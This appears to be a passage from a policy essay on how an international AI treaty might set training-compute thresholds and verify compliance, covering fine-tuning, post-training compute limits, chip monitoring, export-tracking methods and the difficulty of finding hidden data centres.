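### Compute and danger

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, an early critic of compute thresholds, who in 2024 called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her reason was that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing a 2024 paper by Heim and Koessler, define a threshold more modestly, as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. On that view, a large training run is a reason for inspectors to look more closely, but weak grounds for an attack.

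The record so far supports the modest view. All of the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 would have crossed MIRI's line, and none was a superintelligence. By that count, every alarm would have been false, compared with about two in three for a nuclear red line set at latent capability. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MIRI's draft, because those developers broke no rule. After a ban, most companies would stay below the limit, and one that secretly exceeded it would give more reason for suspicion. The draft also allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

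Developers can also make a model more capable without a large new training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several ways, including giving a finished model more computing time for each question and using a strong model to train a smaller one. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for new tasks, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. Existing large models therefore resemble enriched uranium, in that most of the work is already done. MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training addresses this, but 16 chips could reach that limit in about 145 days.

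Limits on the compute used after training would be harder to enforce. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that these limits would also weaken over time, since better methods let a model do the same work with less computation. Scher and colleagues concede that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. Their draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, they did not think existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer. They add that controls on use would also be needed if AI could automate a substantial part of its own development. A year later Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's research, so a treaty signed today would probably need those more intrusive controls.

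### What inspectors could check

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two, but not the third, to remain manageable even if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

Inspectors could monitor known chips by combining cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeated runs of declared work. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Training methods that tolerate slower connections would weaken this safeguard. Monitoring built into the chips could eventually replace most visits, but Scher and colleagues think making it secure against a capable state would take two to five years. Until then, inspectors need physical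 access, which armed forces and intelligence agencies will resist.

Governments could introduce some simpler checks sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to verify where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce all of these in about a year. They designed them for American export controls but suggest an international agreement could use them too.

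The greatest weakness of a training-compute trigger is that chips can be hidden. In one study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a method based on satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips would need only 23 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, yet its cooling equipment is like a hospital's or a hotel's. Koopmanschap and Barten add that outsiders could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tried to conceal it. They caution that their figure for visible sites rests on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

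Sales records help more than satellites. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Developers could also spread training across many small sites, and Rahman, of MIRI, concludes that this would defeat a rule aimed only at large clusters. Rahman recommends tracking individual chips, limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered hardware, and encouraging whistleblowers. Training is less efficient when it is spread out, so developers would need more chips, which would make it harder to evade a good register.

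If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for those made before the treaty. These would gradually wear out, since AI chips usually last only a few years, but better training methods would let the surviving chips do more. If training became three times as efficient each year, a hidden cluster that lost half its chips every year would still become more dangerous, because it could do the equivalent of one and a half times as much training each year as the year before.
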